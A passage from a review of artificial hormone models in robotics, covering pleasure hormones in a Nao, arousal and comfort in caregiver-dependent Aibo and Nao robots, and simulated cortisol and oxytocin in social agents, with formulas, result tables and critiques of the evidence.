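| Chose the black dog | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Found the hidden resource | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average attention to normal ball | 16.5 seconds | 15.9 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Average attention to "shrinking" ball | 50.0 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 18.6 seconds |

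The pattern is consistent, but each column describes a single robot, so the ten trials show how reliably that robot behaved and are only weak evidence of how another robot raised the same way would behave. Short-term memory is also a simpler explanation for the hidden-resource results than an idea of permanent objects. Feedback loops in the network provided this memory by sustaining the activity linked to the resource after the resource had disappeared. In its three failures, the robot from the enriched laboratory drove past the hiding place while that activity was still high.

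*From Sensorimotor Experiences to Cognitive Development* presents the results as evidence that richer experience leads to greater cognitive ability. The results do not show the separate effect of the receptors, because all three robots had the same hormone system and the network did the learning. They also do not show what happens when conditions change after a robot has adapted. In his thesis, Lones lists retraining an adapted robot in a new environment as future work. This test matters because a receptor that has become very sensitive to a past danger may keep the robot from discovering that the danger has gone.

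## Hormones as a model of pleasure

Most of the hormones described so far signal trouble, such as a growing deficit, a predator in view or a rival in the way. In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) gave a humanoid robot a hormone that rises when the robot's situation improves. They called it a pleasure hormone and tested whether it helps the robot survive, including when its release does not depend on the robot's needs.

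### Liking, wanting and reward

Psychologists treat liking and wanting as separate processes, although people usually want what they like. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) puts the words in quotation marks when they refer to processes that an experimenter can detect from outside, whether or not they are conscious. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to something, such as a sweet taste. "Wanting", also called incentive salience, is the pull that something exerts on behaviour. In reinforcement learning, reward is the score that shapes later choices.

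"Liking" and "wanting" do not always go together. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) notes that people with an addiction may strongly "want" a drug that they no longer "like" much. The two also differ in their brain chemistry. Opioids affect "liking", which researchers judge in animals by facial reactions to tastes. Changes in dopamine signalling affect how hard an animal will work for food but do not reliably shift "liking", according to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*. Edmund Rolls disagrees with such a sharp division. In his theory, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, whatever makes something a goal explains both the effort to get it and the emotion on receiving it.

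Liking, wanting and learning are hard to separate in an animal, because it usually enjoys good food, is drawn to it and learns where to find it again. In a robot, the designer decides what releases a pleasure signal, what the signal acts on and whether the robot learns from it. Earlier robots with pleasure, including Gadanho and Hallam's, mostly used it as a reward for learning. Lewis and Cañamero's robot did not learn. Its pleasure hormone changed only how strongly the food and drink in view attracted it, so "liking" acted directly on "wanting".

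### A robot with hunger and thirst

The robot was a Nao, a small walking humanoid, in an arena two metres square. Red balls served as food and green balls as drink. The robot found them with its camera and consumed them by reaching out a hand. It had two essential variables, energy and hydration, each with an ideal value of 100 and a lethal limit of 0. The deficit in each grew by 0.4 per second, so a robot that started with deficits of 20 and found nothing would die after 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Each bite or sip reduced the matching deficit by 10, and the balls never ran out.

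Hunger and thirst follow the same formula as the Lego robot's motivations:

hunger = energy deficit × (1 + *α* × food cue)

thirst = hydration deficit × (1 + *α* × drink cue)

A cue is stronger when the ball looks larger, which usually means it is nearer. The weight on cues, *α*, is 0.01 times the pleasure hormone's concentration, so the hormone raises this weight when things are going well. In the Lego robots' contest, the hormone instead lowered the weight when things were going badly.

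The controller samples each deficit every half-second and calculates how fast it is changing. If the deficit starts to fall faster or rise more slowly, the controller releases hormone in proportion to that change in rate (the negative second derivative of the deficit). A bite that removes 10 units of the deficit at once triggers the release of 16 units of hormone. A deficit that fell at a constant rate would trigger no release after the first moment, but the Nao eats in separate bites, so each one triggers a new release.

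The hormone decays towards a background level of 10. Each second it loses 19 per cent of the amount above that level, which gives a half-life of 3.3 seconds. The weight on cues is therefore 0.1 when the robot has not eaten or drunk for a while, and 0.26 just after one bite.

Lewis and Cañamero used this mechanism as one of three forms of pleasure. In the second, the hormone stays at a fixed level whatever happens, which they compare to the effect of a drug or a pathological condition. In the third, eating or drinking releases an extra 40 units regardless of how much the robot needs the food or drink, as if it simply tasted good.

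### How they measured well-being

Lewis and Cañamero used a geometric mean, so that healthy variables could not hide a severe deficit as they could in Lones's comfort measure. For two deficits, *d*₁ and *d*₂, their discomfort score is:

discomfort = 100 − √((100 − *d*₁) × (100 − *d*₂))

A robot that has died of thirst with no energy deficit has an average deficit of only 50 but a discomfort of 100. A living robot with both deficits at 60 has a discomfort of 60. Lewis and Cañamero also recorded the variance of the deficits, which is high when one deficit is much greater than the other.

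Two further measures describe how the robot divided its time. Persistence is continuing to work on a need after the other need has become greater. Opportunism is starting to work on the lesser need, usually because its resource is in view. Both measures include time lost in failed attempts to reach a resource.

### When more pleasure helps

The first experiment used four food balls and four drink balls, all easy to see. Lewis and Cañamero compared three fixed hormone levels with the level that responded to satisfied needs. Each version had ten six-minute runs. The second experiment repeated the comparison in a harder arena, with food in one area, drink in another and a large box between them. The robot often had to search before it could see what it needed.

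| Hormone | Weight on cues (*α*) | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, hard arena | Variance, easy arena | Variance, hard arena | Deaths in 10 runs, hard arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, fixed | 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 28.0 | 44.9 | 9 |
| Medium, fixed | 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 59.3 | 146.9 | 2 |
| High, fixed | 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 71.2 | 192.4 | 4 |
| Released by satisfied needs | 0.1 at rest, higher after eating or drinking | 39.7 | 61.9 | 47.0 | 89.1 | 5 |

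No robot died in the easy arena, and the highest fixed level gave the least discomfort. A robot that weights cues heavily stays at a ball longer and satisfies more of its need before it leaves. Staying longer does little harm when the other resource is nearby. In informal tests, Lewis and Cañamero found that the robot still managed well at much higher levels.

In the hard arena, the robot nearly always died at the lowest level, because it left each resource before taking enough to last through the next search. The highest level again gave the lowest average discomfort, but the medium level had the fewest deaths. The robot dies when either deficit reaches the limit, so one that keeps eating while it grows thirsty risks dying of thirst. A high level also made the robot more likely to turn aside for a resource it needed less.

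The evidence for a constant moderate level comes from few deaths. The difference between nine deaths and two is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences among the other three versions are much less certain. If seven deaths fell at random across 20 runs, a split between two versions at least as uneven as five and two would occur about one time in three. The name "constant pleasure" also overstates what this condition is, because a hormone that never changes is just a fixed weight on cues, like the one in the Lego robot's original controller.

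### How persistence and opportunism came apart

With fixed hormone levels, the robot's persistence and opportunism tended to rise together. When satisfying needs released the hormone instead, the robot was about as persistent as with the medium fixed level but about as opportunistic as with the low one, in both arenas.

For example, suppose the robot has an energy deficit of 40 and a hydration deficit of 48, with a food cue of 1 and no drink in view. Its thirst is 48, so it chooses food only if its hunger is above 48. The table compares a robot that is already eating with one that sees the food while looking for a drink, ten seconds after its last bite.

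| Hormone | Hunger while eating | Choice | Hunger when food comes into view | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, fixed | 44 | Leave | 44 | Walk on |
| Medium, fixed | 54 | Stay | 54 | Stop to eat |
| Released by a bite | 50.4 | Stay | 44.8 | Walk on |

The needs and the cue are the same in both situations, so a fixed level produces the same response in both. The level of released hormone is high only right after a bite, when the robot is standing in front of the food. By the time the robot has walked away, the hormone has nearly returned to its background level, and other food distracts the robot less.

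The hormone raises the weight on every cue, not just food, so a drink ball beside the food would also become more attractive. It favours eating only because food is usually the strongest cue in view when the robot has just eaten.

A designer can therefore raise persistence by increasing the amount released per bite, and keep opportunism low with a low background level. Lewis and Cañamero argue that this gives the changing hormone more potential than any fixed level. Their results do not yet show this advantage, though they had not tuned the hormone's release, background level or decay for performance. The medium fixed level gave less discomfort than the changing hormone in both arenas and fewer deaths in the hard one. A direct test would be to increase the amount released per bite and compare the robot with one using the best fixed level in the same arena.

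### Pleasure from a scarce resource

In the third experiment, Lewis and Cañamero tested whether the extra hormone that eating or drinking releases regardless of need would do harm by drawing the robot to the wrong resource. They kept a box in the middle of the arena and used either four balls of each kind or six food balls and two drink balls. To make differences between the two resources easier to see, they reduced each bite or sip from 10 units to 7 and doubled the hormone released for a given improvement. They ran each of the five conditions ten times.

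| Balls | Extra pleasure from | Deaths in 10 runs | Discomfort | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 food, 4 drink | Neither | 0 | 47.4 | 61.8 |
| 4 food, 4 drink | Drink | 0 | 43.4 | 81.5 |
| 6 food, 2 drink | Neither | 4 | 57.6 | 76.2 |
| 6 food, 2 drink | Drink | 1 | 50.1 | 98.0 |
| 6 food, 2 drink | Food | 3 | 52.2 | 105.5 |

When drink was scarce, extra pleasure from drinking gave the best results. Each sip released about 62 units of hormone instead of 22, so the robot kept drinking longer after hunger had become its greater need and began its next long search with more water in reserve. Without the extra pleasure, thirst was the greater need for most of the robot's life, an imbalance that the extra pleasure largely corrected.

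Extra pleasure from the plentiful food also reduced discomfort, which Lewis and Cañamero had not expected. They explain that the robot ate so much that its thirst became far greater than its hunger. When it found a drink, thirst remained its greater need for longer, so it drank more as well. Both deficits fell on average, but thirst was the greater need even more often than before, and two of the three deaths were from thirst.

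This result makes it harder to say why pleasure from drinking helped. Some of the benefit may have come from a generally higher hormone level, which had also reduced discomfort in the first two experiments. Lewis and Cañamero did not test a robot that received extra pleasure from both resources, or one with a fixed hormone level. The difference in deaths, four against one, is also small. If five deaths fell at random across the 20 runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time.

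The experiment also did not fully separate pleasure from need, because everything the robot consumed was nutritious, even though the extra hormone did not depend on nutrition. Lewis and Cañamero acknowledge that they could have produced a similar effect by making the ordinary hormone more sensitive to one deficit. The two designs would differ if some foods were less nourishing than others. With taste as a separate source of pleasure, a robot could keep eating a poor food long enough to survive on it, but it could also become attached to something pleasant but useless.

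Animals have separate signals for taste and nutrition. *Sugar addiction*, a review of the evidence on sugar, reports that mice prefer sugar to a calorie-free sweetener unless they lack certain neurons that respond to glucose. Dayan suggests that because digestion is slow, taste is useful as an early estimate of a food's value, which signals from the gut can later correct. In his simulations, an accurate early estimate greatly sped up learning when the benefit of food arrived nine steps after the food. The Nao's food took effect immediately and the robot did not learn, so taste could not help it in this way.

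### Pleasure as a reward for learning

Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013), in *Hedonic Value*, had earlier built pleasure into the reward of a simulated agent. The agent had drives for hunger, fatigue and curiosity, and it learned when to eat, rest or interact with the objects it met. It used an actor-critic method, in which one part of the program chooses actions and another predicts the reward that will follow. A hormone marked the moments when the agent should learn, by rising whenever an internal variable changed suddenly. The reward itself came from a formula:

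reward = improvement / (remaining deficit × (1 + *e*))

Here *e* is higher when the agent meets objects more often, so an improvement is worth more where objects are rare. Improvement is mainly the reduction in the agent's greatest need. If hunger is 0.8, fatigue is 0.2 and curiosity is 0, reducing hunger by 0.1 counts over eight times as much as reducing fatigue by 0.1.

Because the formula divides by the remaining deficit, it also gives a larger reward for the same amount of food when the agent is nearly satisfied. For an agent with hunger as its only need, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 earns a quarter of the reward for a fall from 0.3 to 0.2. Cos and colleagues intended to reward the agent for approaching its ideal state, but they also cite evidence that animals enjoy food less as they fill up. The formula reproduces this decline only at the end, when eating no longer reduces any deficit.

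The agent ran 20 times in each of three environments. Every object allowed all three behaviours in the easiest environment but only one in the hardest. After learning, the agent needed an average of 11 behaviours to satisfy all its needs in the easiest environment, 18 in the intermediate one and 26 in the hardest. In the easiest, 72 per cent of its choices matched a simple rule of always serving the greatest need, even though the program made a fifth of its choices at random. In the intermediate environment, 65 per cent matched. In the hardest, the agent mostly did whatever the nearest object allowed.

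That shift is sensible, but the hedonic formula may not have caused it. An agent that meets only a bed cannot eat, however hungry it is, so an ordinary reward might have taught it the same habit. Cos and colleagues compared environments but not reward formulas, and they accept that an agent can learn adaptive behaviour from a fixed reward. They also supplied the value of *e*, so the agent did not have to learn how rare objects were.

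### A dopamine level for a social robot

*A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* (Maroto-Gómez, Burguete-Alventosa and colleagues, 2024) combines learning with a pleasure term adapted from Cañamero and Lewis's work. The robot, Mini, is a companion for older adults that can become hungry, thirsty, tired or bored. Each motivation has its own dopamine level, which is a single number rather than a signal in a simulated basal ganglia, the brain structures involved in selecting actions. The number is the sum of pleasure and a learned signal that compares the reward Mini receives with the reward it expected. Pleasure is greater when an action removes more of a deficit and when the deficit is large, so food is more pleasant when Mini is hungry. In this respect, the model is closer to the animal evidence than the formula of Cos and colleagues is.

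In simulation, the robot Mini saw a piece of toy broccoli after 70 seconds and ate it after 290. At first, its dopamine rose only when it ate. After 100 rounds, its dopamine rose when it saw the broccoli instead. If the reward was late, dopamine dropped when Mini had learned to expect it. Mini's dopamine also rose at the sight of a person who usually stroked it and fell at the sight of one who usually hit it.

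Maroto-Gómez and colleagues then ran the trained model on the real robot for five minutes. Its well-being, defined as 100 minus the average deficit, started at 50 and stayed around 90 for much of the run. However, an experimenter sat in front of Mini and gave it cards representing food and water when it asked for them. This single run shows that the system works on a real robot, but without a comparison controller it doesn't show how much dopamine or pleasure contributed. The name "dopamine" also blurs the distinction between "liking" and "wanting". A signal that rises at the sight of food and drives the robot to eat is closer to what neuroscientists call "wanting", but the model adds pleasure to the same signal.

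### What "pleasure" means in these robots

In all three systems, pleasure is defined by its function. In the Nao, it signals improvement and keeps the robot doing its current activity. In the agent of Cos and colleagues, it is a score that shapes future choices, and in Mini it is part of a number used to rank motivations. The experiments measured survival, deficits and choices, and those results would be the same if the variable had a neutral name such as "persistence signal".

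Researchers studying animals can at least check "liking" separately from "wanting" by watching an animal's face as it tastes something. This isn't possible with the Nao robot. Lewis and Cañamero decided which events would count as pleasant and observed only how the robot then pursued food and drink.

Even in people, such behaviour is not a reliable sign of enjoyment. Berridge describes an experiment in which thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces poured and drank more afterwards, although their reported mood had not changed. A Nao that stays longer at the green ball gives still less reason to infer enjoyment, because the formula for *α* fully accounts for the behaviour. These experiments did not test whether a robot with a different kind of body could feel its functional pleasure.

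## Arousal, comfort and attachment

The Nao's pleasure hormone rose when the robot fed itself, but some robots rely on a person to change their internal state. In *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions*, Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues (2012) describe a robot dog that becomes aroused when it meets too many new things and calms down when someone strokes it or shows it a face. The design draws on research into infants and their caregivers. Cañamero's group later gave simulated agents cortisol and oxytocin so that the agents could calm or upset one another.

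### What the robots borrow from attachment theory

Attachment theory, founded by the psychiatrist John Bowlby, concerns the bond between an infant and its main caregiver. Bowlby called the caregiver a secure base that the infant leaves to explore and returns to when distressed. He described the bond as a control system in which distress makes the infant cry or move closer to the caregiver, whose presence reduces the distress.

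The psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed a test of this bond, the Strange Situation, in which a caregiver leaves an infant with a stranger and researchers observe what happens when the caregiver returns. Securely attached infants cope with the separation and trust the caregiver to come back. Insecurely attached infants cry for longer or reject the caregiver's approach. Psychologists relate these differences partly to the caregiver's sensitivity (skill in reading the infant's signals) and responsiveness (how promptly the caregiver answers them).

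In *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*, Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero (2014) studied the stress of exploring, leaving out separation and strangers. They take their account of that stress from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who proposed that low arousal leads to exploration, while a conflict between what an animal expects and what it perceives raises arousal. They also cite evidence that a caregiver's comfort releases opioids in the infant, which can lower the stress hormone cortisol. Company has a similar effect in some other animals. In *Social Buffering as a Tool for Improving Rodent Welfare*, Denommé and Mason note that rodents release less corticosterone, their main stress hormone, in response to novelty when they have a companion.

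### How novelty and comfort change arousal

The robot dog, a Sony Aibo, stood on a child's play mat among colourful toys. It learned what it sensed with two neural networks. One stored patterns and tried to recall the pattern in front of it, and the other sorted patterns into categories. In a familiar scene, the first network recalls accurately and the second hardly changes. The controller therefore calculated novelty, *n*, from the errors of the first and the adjustments of the second:

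*n* = (recall error + category adjustment) / 2

Instantaneous arousal, *i*, is a running average of novelty:

*i*(*t* + 1) = (30 × *i*(*t*) + *n*(*t* + 1)) / 31

This has the same form as Neal and Timmis's gland equation, with a decay constant of 30/31, or about 0.97. Sustained arousal, *a*, is a running average of *i* when the robot has no comfort:

*a*(*t*) = (10 × *a*(*t* − 1) + *i*(*t*)) / 11

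When the robot has comfort, *k*, sustained arousal falls instead:

*a*(*t*) = *a*(*t* − 1) − 0.2 × *k*(*t*)

Stroking the robot adds 0.5 to comfort, and so does a face in front of its camera. Once contact ends, comfort falls at each step to a fixed fraction, *β*, of its previous value. It never reaches zero, so under the printed rule a single stroke would keep arousal from ever rising again. The program presumably had a cut-off, as the later Nao version does.

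When sustained arousal is 0.2 or lower, the robot turns to the right to find something new. Between 0.2 and 0.6, it stays still and learns the scene. At 0.6 or above, it moves its head around to look for a face. It also barks if instantaneous arousal reaches 0.8.

A person can calm the robot much faster than it can calm itself. With steady stroking, sustained arousal falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in four steps. Without comfort, the same fall takes about 46 steps, even if both kinds of arousal start at 0.6 and novelty drops to zero immediately. In practice it takes longer, because novelty fades only as the networks learn the scene. The equations include no other way for the robot to calm itself.

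In the Aibo, arousal affects learning by determining how long the robot looks at each scene. It does not change the networks' learning rate.

Cañamero describes arousal as an internal parameter, and neither study calls it a hormone. She does, however, describe the pleasure in her group's robots as the release of simulated hormones. The difference is mainly in the name, because arousal behaves much like an artificial hormone, although it has no receptors and acts only through thresholds that switch behaviours on and off.

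### Attentive and hands-off caregivers

In the first Aibo experiment, an experimenter played two kinds of caregiver, with ten runs of ten minutes each. The attentive caregiver answered every call from the robot. The hands-off caregiver stroked the robot a few times at the start, when everything was new to it, and then left it alone.

| Caregiver | Average recall error | Average category adjustment |
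|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Hands-off | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Lower values mean the networks had settled better. Attentive care nearly halved the recall error but made little difference to the categories. Hiolle and colleagues explain that an aroused robot looked up and around for a face, which gave it more scenes to learn and less time with the toys. Neglect therefore impaired learning partly because the robot searched for a caregiver. A robot that kept looking at the toys while aroused might have learned well without a caregiver, but the researchers did not test one.

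They also point out that the result depends on slow learning and would not appear in a robot that could memorise a scene at first sight. Even the slow networks could finish learning, given enough time. In an earlier Aibo experiment with responsive and unresponsive caregivers, the robot had learned all the patterns by the end of each run and kept turning in search of new ones.

### "Needy" and "independent" robots at the Science Museum

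Hiolle and colleagues took the Aibo to the London Science Museum for three days to find out whether untrained people would give such care. They gave it two profiles, "needy" and "independent", which differed mainly in how long comfort lasted. Comfort halved in about 14 steps in the needy robot (*β* = 0.95) and 138 in the independent one (*β* = 0.995), so the needy robot barked and searched for a face more often.

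The participants were 21 adults aged 19 to 60, most of them women. Each spent three minutes with each profile, and half met the needy robot first. The experimenters introduced the Aibo as a baby robot that could become overexcited, and explained how to calm it, but did not say how the profiles differed. Participants rated each robot on five-point scales.

| Rating | Needy | Independent | Significant difference? |
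|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 3.85 | 2.71 | Yes |
| Reactivity | 3.43 | 2.16 | Yes |
| Ease of interaction | 3.45 | 2.09 | Yes |
| Willingness to assist | 3.56 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Autonomy | 2.67 | 3.55 | Yes |
| Predictability | 2.93 | 2.47 | No |

People clearly preferred the needy robot, but the reason is uncertain. It also reacted faster, and the largest differences were in enjoyment, reactivity and ease of interaction, so people may have liked its quick responses more than being needed. Hiolle and colleagues proposed a control robot that would behave at random instead of following its arousal. A robot that responded quickly without showing distress would separate the two explanations more directly.

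The evidence from behaviour is weaker than the evidence from the ratings. The robot's touch sensors recorded more contact in the needy condition, but the difference was not significant. An independent coder who did not know the hypotheses watched 100 seconds of video from each interaction. Participants made significantly fewer negative gestures towards the needy robot, while the difference in affectionate gestures fell just short of significance. Negative gestures included holding the robot back or repeatedly picking it up when it turned away. The independent robot turned more often, so people may have restrained it to keep it facing them.

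### A Nao that adapts to its caregiver

The 2014 study moved the model to a Nao, which stepped sideways along a table of coloured objects and saw them from seven positions. Arousal was again a running average of novelty. While comfort, *k*, was above 0.1, the controller ignored novelty and lowered arousal by 0.6 × *k* at each step. During contact, comfort built up gradually:

*k*(*t*) = (*τ* × *k*(*t* − 1) + touch + face) / (*τ* + 1)

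A larger *τ* makes comfort build up more slowly. The table shows the effect of a 1.5-second stroke, assuming the touch reading is 1 throughout and drops to 0 at the end.

| | Needy | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| *τ* | 3 | 8 |
| Fraction of comfort left after each step (*β*) | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Comfort at the end of the stroke | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Time until comfort falls below 0.1 | 1.8 seconds | 9 seconds |

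For those nine seconds, the independent robot can walk past unfamiliar objects without its arousal rising. The needy robot soon responds to novelty again, so it stops more often.

In the first two experiments, a program instead of a human caregiver supplied comfort one second after each request, so both profiles received equally prompt care. Hiolle and colleagues ran each profile ten times with a few objects on the table and ten times with many. With a few objects, both robots moved along the table at a similar pace, but the needy one required comfort far more often. With many objects, the independent robot took 140 seconds to cover the table twice and the needy robot took 170.

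Hiolle and colleagues conclude that the independent robot explored more and the needy robot learned more. They infer the better learning indirectly, from the time the needy robot spent in front of new objects and the fall in its arousal while it was there, and they report no memory test afterwards. The timings come from representative runs, although they say the other runs were similar.

In the third experiment, the robot estimated its caregiver's responsiveness, *R*, on a scale from 0 to 1. While it searched for a person, *R* rose by 0.03 × (1 − *R*) at each step with comfort and fell by the same amount at each step without it. The estimate then set the robot's profile:

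*β* = 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − *R*)

*τ* = 3 + 7 × (1 − *R*)

When *R* is 1, the robot is fully needy. As *R* approaches 0, *β* approaches 1 and comfort hardly fades. If *R* fell below 0, comfort would grow after the person had left. The printed rule does not prevent this, so the program must have limited *R* in some other way.

The experimenter acted as caregiver in five runs, alternating between answering every request and ignoring the robot. In the run Hiolle and colleagues describe, the robot became needier during about 150 seconds of attentive care. The experimenter then ignored two requests, and the robot's estimate of the caregiver's responsiveness fell. When the experimenter comforted the robot again at about 320 seconds, the effect of the comfort lasted longer and the robot went exploring.

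This adaptation suits a household robot because it makes fewer demands on busy people, but it is a poorer model of a secure base. In attachment theory, reliable care gives an infant the confidence to explore, whereas in this robot it makes comfort wear off sooner. Neglect makes the comfort from each touch last longer and does not lead the robot to avoid its caregiver.

### Simulated cortisol and oxytocin

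In these robots, arousal and comfort act much like cortisol and opioids in infants. Khan, Lewis and Cañamero (2020) modelled stress and social support explicitly as hormones in *Modelling the Social Buffering Hypothesis in an Artificial Life Environment*. Social buffering is the idea that support from others reduces the response to stress. The agents existed only in simulation, in groups of six with a fixed rank order. Each agent needed energy and social contact, but only a lack of energy could kill it.

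Three of the six agents shared bonds. A bond is a number between 0 and 2 attached to a particular pair, and it affects how an agent values its partner:

value = rank difference + (bond strength × oxytocin)

The rank difference is negative when the other agent ranks higher. Suppose it is −0.5. Without a bond, the value is also −0.5, and the agent turns away from the other and from any food it occupies. With a bond of 2 and oxytocin at 0.9, the value is 1.3, so the agent approaches. With a bond of 0.5 and oxytocin at 0.4, the value is −0.3, so the agent still turns away.

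Cortisol rises when an agent's deficits exceed the food and company it perceives as available, and falls otherwise. It has no decay constant of its own. High cortisol makes the agent move faster and use more energy. When cortisol is above 0.5, the agent counts as stressed and may avoid or attack others.

Grooming lowers stress in two ways. It directly reduces the cortisol of the agent that receives it, and it releases oxytocin in both agents, which raises the value of a bonded partner. An agent then counts food beside a higher-ranking partner as available, so less cortisol builds up. The printed formula for food matches this account, but the formula for available company contradicts it, because it makes a valued partner count for less.

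Khan and colleagues compared groups without bonds, groups with bonds fixed at 2, and groups in which grooming strengthened bonds and aggression weakened them. Food stayed constant, changed gradually or changed abruptly. They ran each combination 20 times, with three choices of which agents had bonds. The table gives average survival as a percentage of the run, with the range across those three choices.

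| Food supply | No bonds | Fixed bonds | Changing bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 32.8 | 49.0–53.0 | 34.8–46.7 |
| Gradual change | 21.7 | 34.3–37.3 | 30.3–30.7 |
| Abrupt change | 21.6 | 33.3–36.6 | 31.0–36.6 |

Every group with bonds outlived the groups without them, and fixed bonds often lowered cortisol in the unbonded members too. However, the groups without bonds also had no oxytocin, so the experiment does not separate the effects of bonds from those of oxytocin.

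### When a bond becomes a source of stress

Agents with changing bonds lived shorter lives than agents with fixed bonds in eight of the nine comparisons. Hunger raised cortisol, and stressed agents attacked their partners, which weakened the bond. A weaker bond made grooming less likely, and in some runs the bond never recovered. This decline could also begin when a stressed, higher-ranking agent outside the bond attacked a bonded agent, which then attacked its lower-ranking partner.

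Bonded agents could be more stressed than their unbonded neighbours. When the three lowest-ranking agents had changing bonds and food was constant, their cortisol averaged 0.50, compared with 0.31 for the others. The bonded agents attacked only their own partners. This follows from the design if stressed agents attack those below them, because the only agents ranked below a member of this trio were its partners.

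When food varied abruptly, the slow change in cortisol also caused stress from a shortage to carry over into the next period of plenty. As a result, attacks between partners increased while food was abundant in two of the three bonding arrangements.

Khan and Cañamero (2022), in *The Long-Term Efficacy of "Social Buffering" in Artificial Social Agents*, gave oxytocin a second effect, raising the cortisol level an agent could tolerate before it became stressed. They found that the long-term benefit of social buffering depended on how agents perceived their bonds. Early interactions between partners and the harshness of the surroundings both influenced this perception. An unlucky start could therefore affect an agent long afterwards, as it did in the robots with changing receptors.

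In Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, cortisol also changes what an agent needs. A rise of 0.05 in cortisol lowers the ideal energy level by about 0.1, so the agent seeks less food when food is scarce. Oxytocin, *O*, sets the stress threshold:

threshold = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−15 × (*O* − 0.65)))

The threshold is 0.55 at an oxytocin level of 0.5 and 0.95 at a level of 0.8. Oxytocin falls by 0.01 per step, so an agent loses most of this protection within 30 steps of its last grooming.

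Khan ran 24 simulations for each type of agent in each of three worlds. Agents whose cortisol adjusted their energy target lived 13 per cent longer on average than agents with fixed targets. Adding the effects of oxytocin raised this gain to 29 per cent. Khan also measured stability as the distance from the ideal values, but survival is better evidence because an agent can improve its stability score by lowering its ideal instead of eating.

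In the harshest world, the reported thresholds averaged 0.45, although the model's formula cannot give a value below 0.5. The average may include dead agents, or the program may have used another rule. The model also has no penalty for repeated adjustment, which Khan names as an important limitation.

### Attached to a person, or regulated by one?

People regulate the Aibo and the Nao, but neither robot is attached to anyone. An attached infant prefers a particular person, seeks that person out and protests at separation. The robots do none of this. Any detected face or pressure on the right sensor comforts them, and they keep no record of who provided it. The adaptive Nao's estimate of responsiveness comes closest to a history with a caregiver, but the robot would apply the old estimate to a new caregiver.

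A test of attachment would need two caregivers, one who always responded to the robot and one who ignored it. An attached robot should later seek out the responsive caregiver when both are present. To do so, it would have to recognise individuals and keep a separate value for each.

Khan's bonded agents have a separate value for each partner and lose something when a bond breaks, so they model attachment more closely than the robots do. But the experimenters chose which agents had bonds, so the simulations show the effects of a bond but not how one forms.

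Some social robots can tell their users apart. In *A biologically inspired decision-making system for the autonomous adaptive behavior*, Maroto-Gómez, Castro-González and colleagues (2023) gave the companion robot Mini a profile of each user that includes name, age and favourite activities. The system combines the user's preferences with their requests, a calendar of planned activities and the robot's artificial needs. The profile personalises what Mini does with each user, but it is not a bond with them. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues also describe an earlier design by Samani and Saadatian that comes closer to a bond, because simulated endocrine responses and the level of the relationship with the user both affect the robot's decisions.

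### What a robot's distress does to people

People watching the office robot asked the experimenters to leave it alone, although nobody had designed its spinning as an appeal. The Aibo's barking and searching were meant to bring people closer, and the museum visitors said they were willing to help. Attentive care improved the Aibo's recall in the laboratory, so these signals were useful for more than holding people's attention.

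The same mechanism lets a designer increase the robot's demands on people by making comfort fade faster, without giving the robot any new need. The adaptive Nao also directs the most requests to the people who respond most reliably. Hiolle and colleagues treat a response as a sign that the person is willing to interact. The robot would interpret a response made out of pity or worry the same way, and would call on that person more often.

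Appearance may also contribute. Hiolle and colleagues acknowledge that Aibo appeals to most adults. *The 'Aww' Factor* (Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues, 2026) examines cuteness as a trigger for people's tendency to care for robots. The museum study held appearance constant, so the robot's looks cannot explain the preference for the needy profile, but they may have raised the ratings of both profiles.

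After 30-minute sessions with Mini, 19 people rated the robot 4.16 out of 5 for likability and 4.28 for intelligence, but only 3.15 for security. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues suggest that people felt less secure because they could not influence the robot's decisions. The Aibo's visitors had an obvious way to influence it, because stroking it stopped its distress. That may be part of what they enjoyed, but three minutes with each robot is too short to show whether they would still enjoy it after weeks of being called by the robot.

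## What a hormone adds to an ordinary control variable

The Aibo's arousal was a running average of novelty, and the same formula could describe an artificial hormone. Mathematically, an artificial hormone is just a decaying sum that multiplies other quantities, so any network with memory could do the same job without glands, receptors or biological names. A hormone could still make a controller easier to design, train or understand, but experiments have to show that it does.

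### The equivalence

Take the usual gland rule with a single input, *x*, a release rate, *α*, and a decay constant, *β*:

*c*(*t* + 1) = *β* × *c*(*t*) + *α* × *x*(*t*)

Starting from zero and applying the rule repeatedly gives:

*c*(*t*) = *α* × (*x*(*t* − 1) + *β* × *x*(*t* − 2) + *β*² × *x*(*t* − 3) + …)

The concentration is a weighted sum of past inputs in which older inputs count less. Now take an artificial neuron that has a connection to itself and no sigmoid function. Its output, *h*, follows this rule:

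*h*(*t* + 1) = *a* × *h*(*t*) + *b* × *x*(*t*)

If *a* equals *β* and *b* equals *α*, the neuron's output equals the hormone concentration at every step. Training could produce those two weights.

The receptor is just as easy to reproduce. Suppose it multiplies every weight of another neuron by 1 + (*c* × *S*), where *S* is the sensitivity. The neuron's total, *u*, then becomes:

*u* × (1 + *c* × *S*) = *u* + *S* × *c* × *u*

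The network only has to multiply *u* by the output of the memory neuron. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a common type of network with memory, already contain cells that keep a fraction of their contents at each step and gates that multiply one signal by another. A network without multiplication can approximate the product if it has enough neurons.

An LSTM can also learn to forget faster in some situations than in others, which a hormone with a fixed decay constant cannot do. The hormone is therefore a restricted version of a mechanism engineers already use, so any advantage it has over an LSTM must come from that restriction.

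### Why the form might still matter

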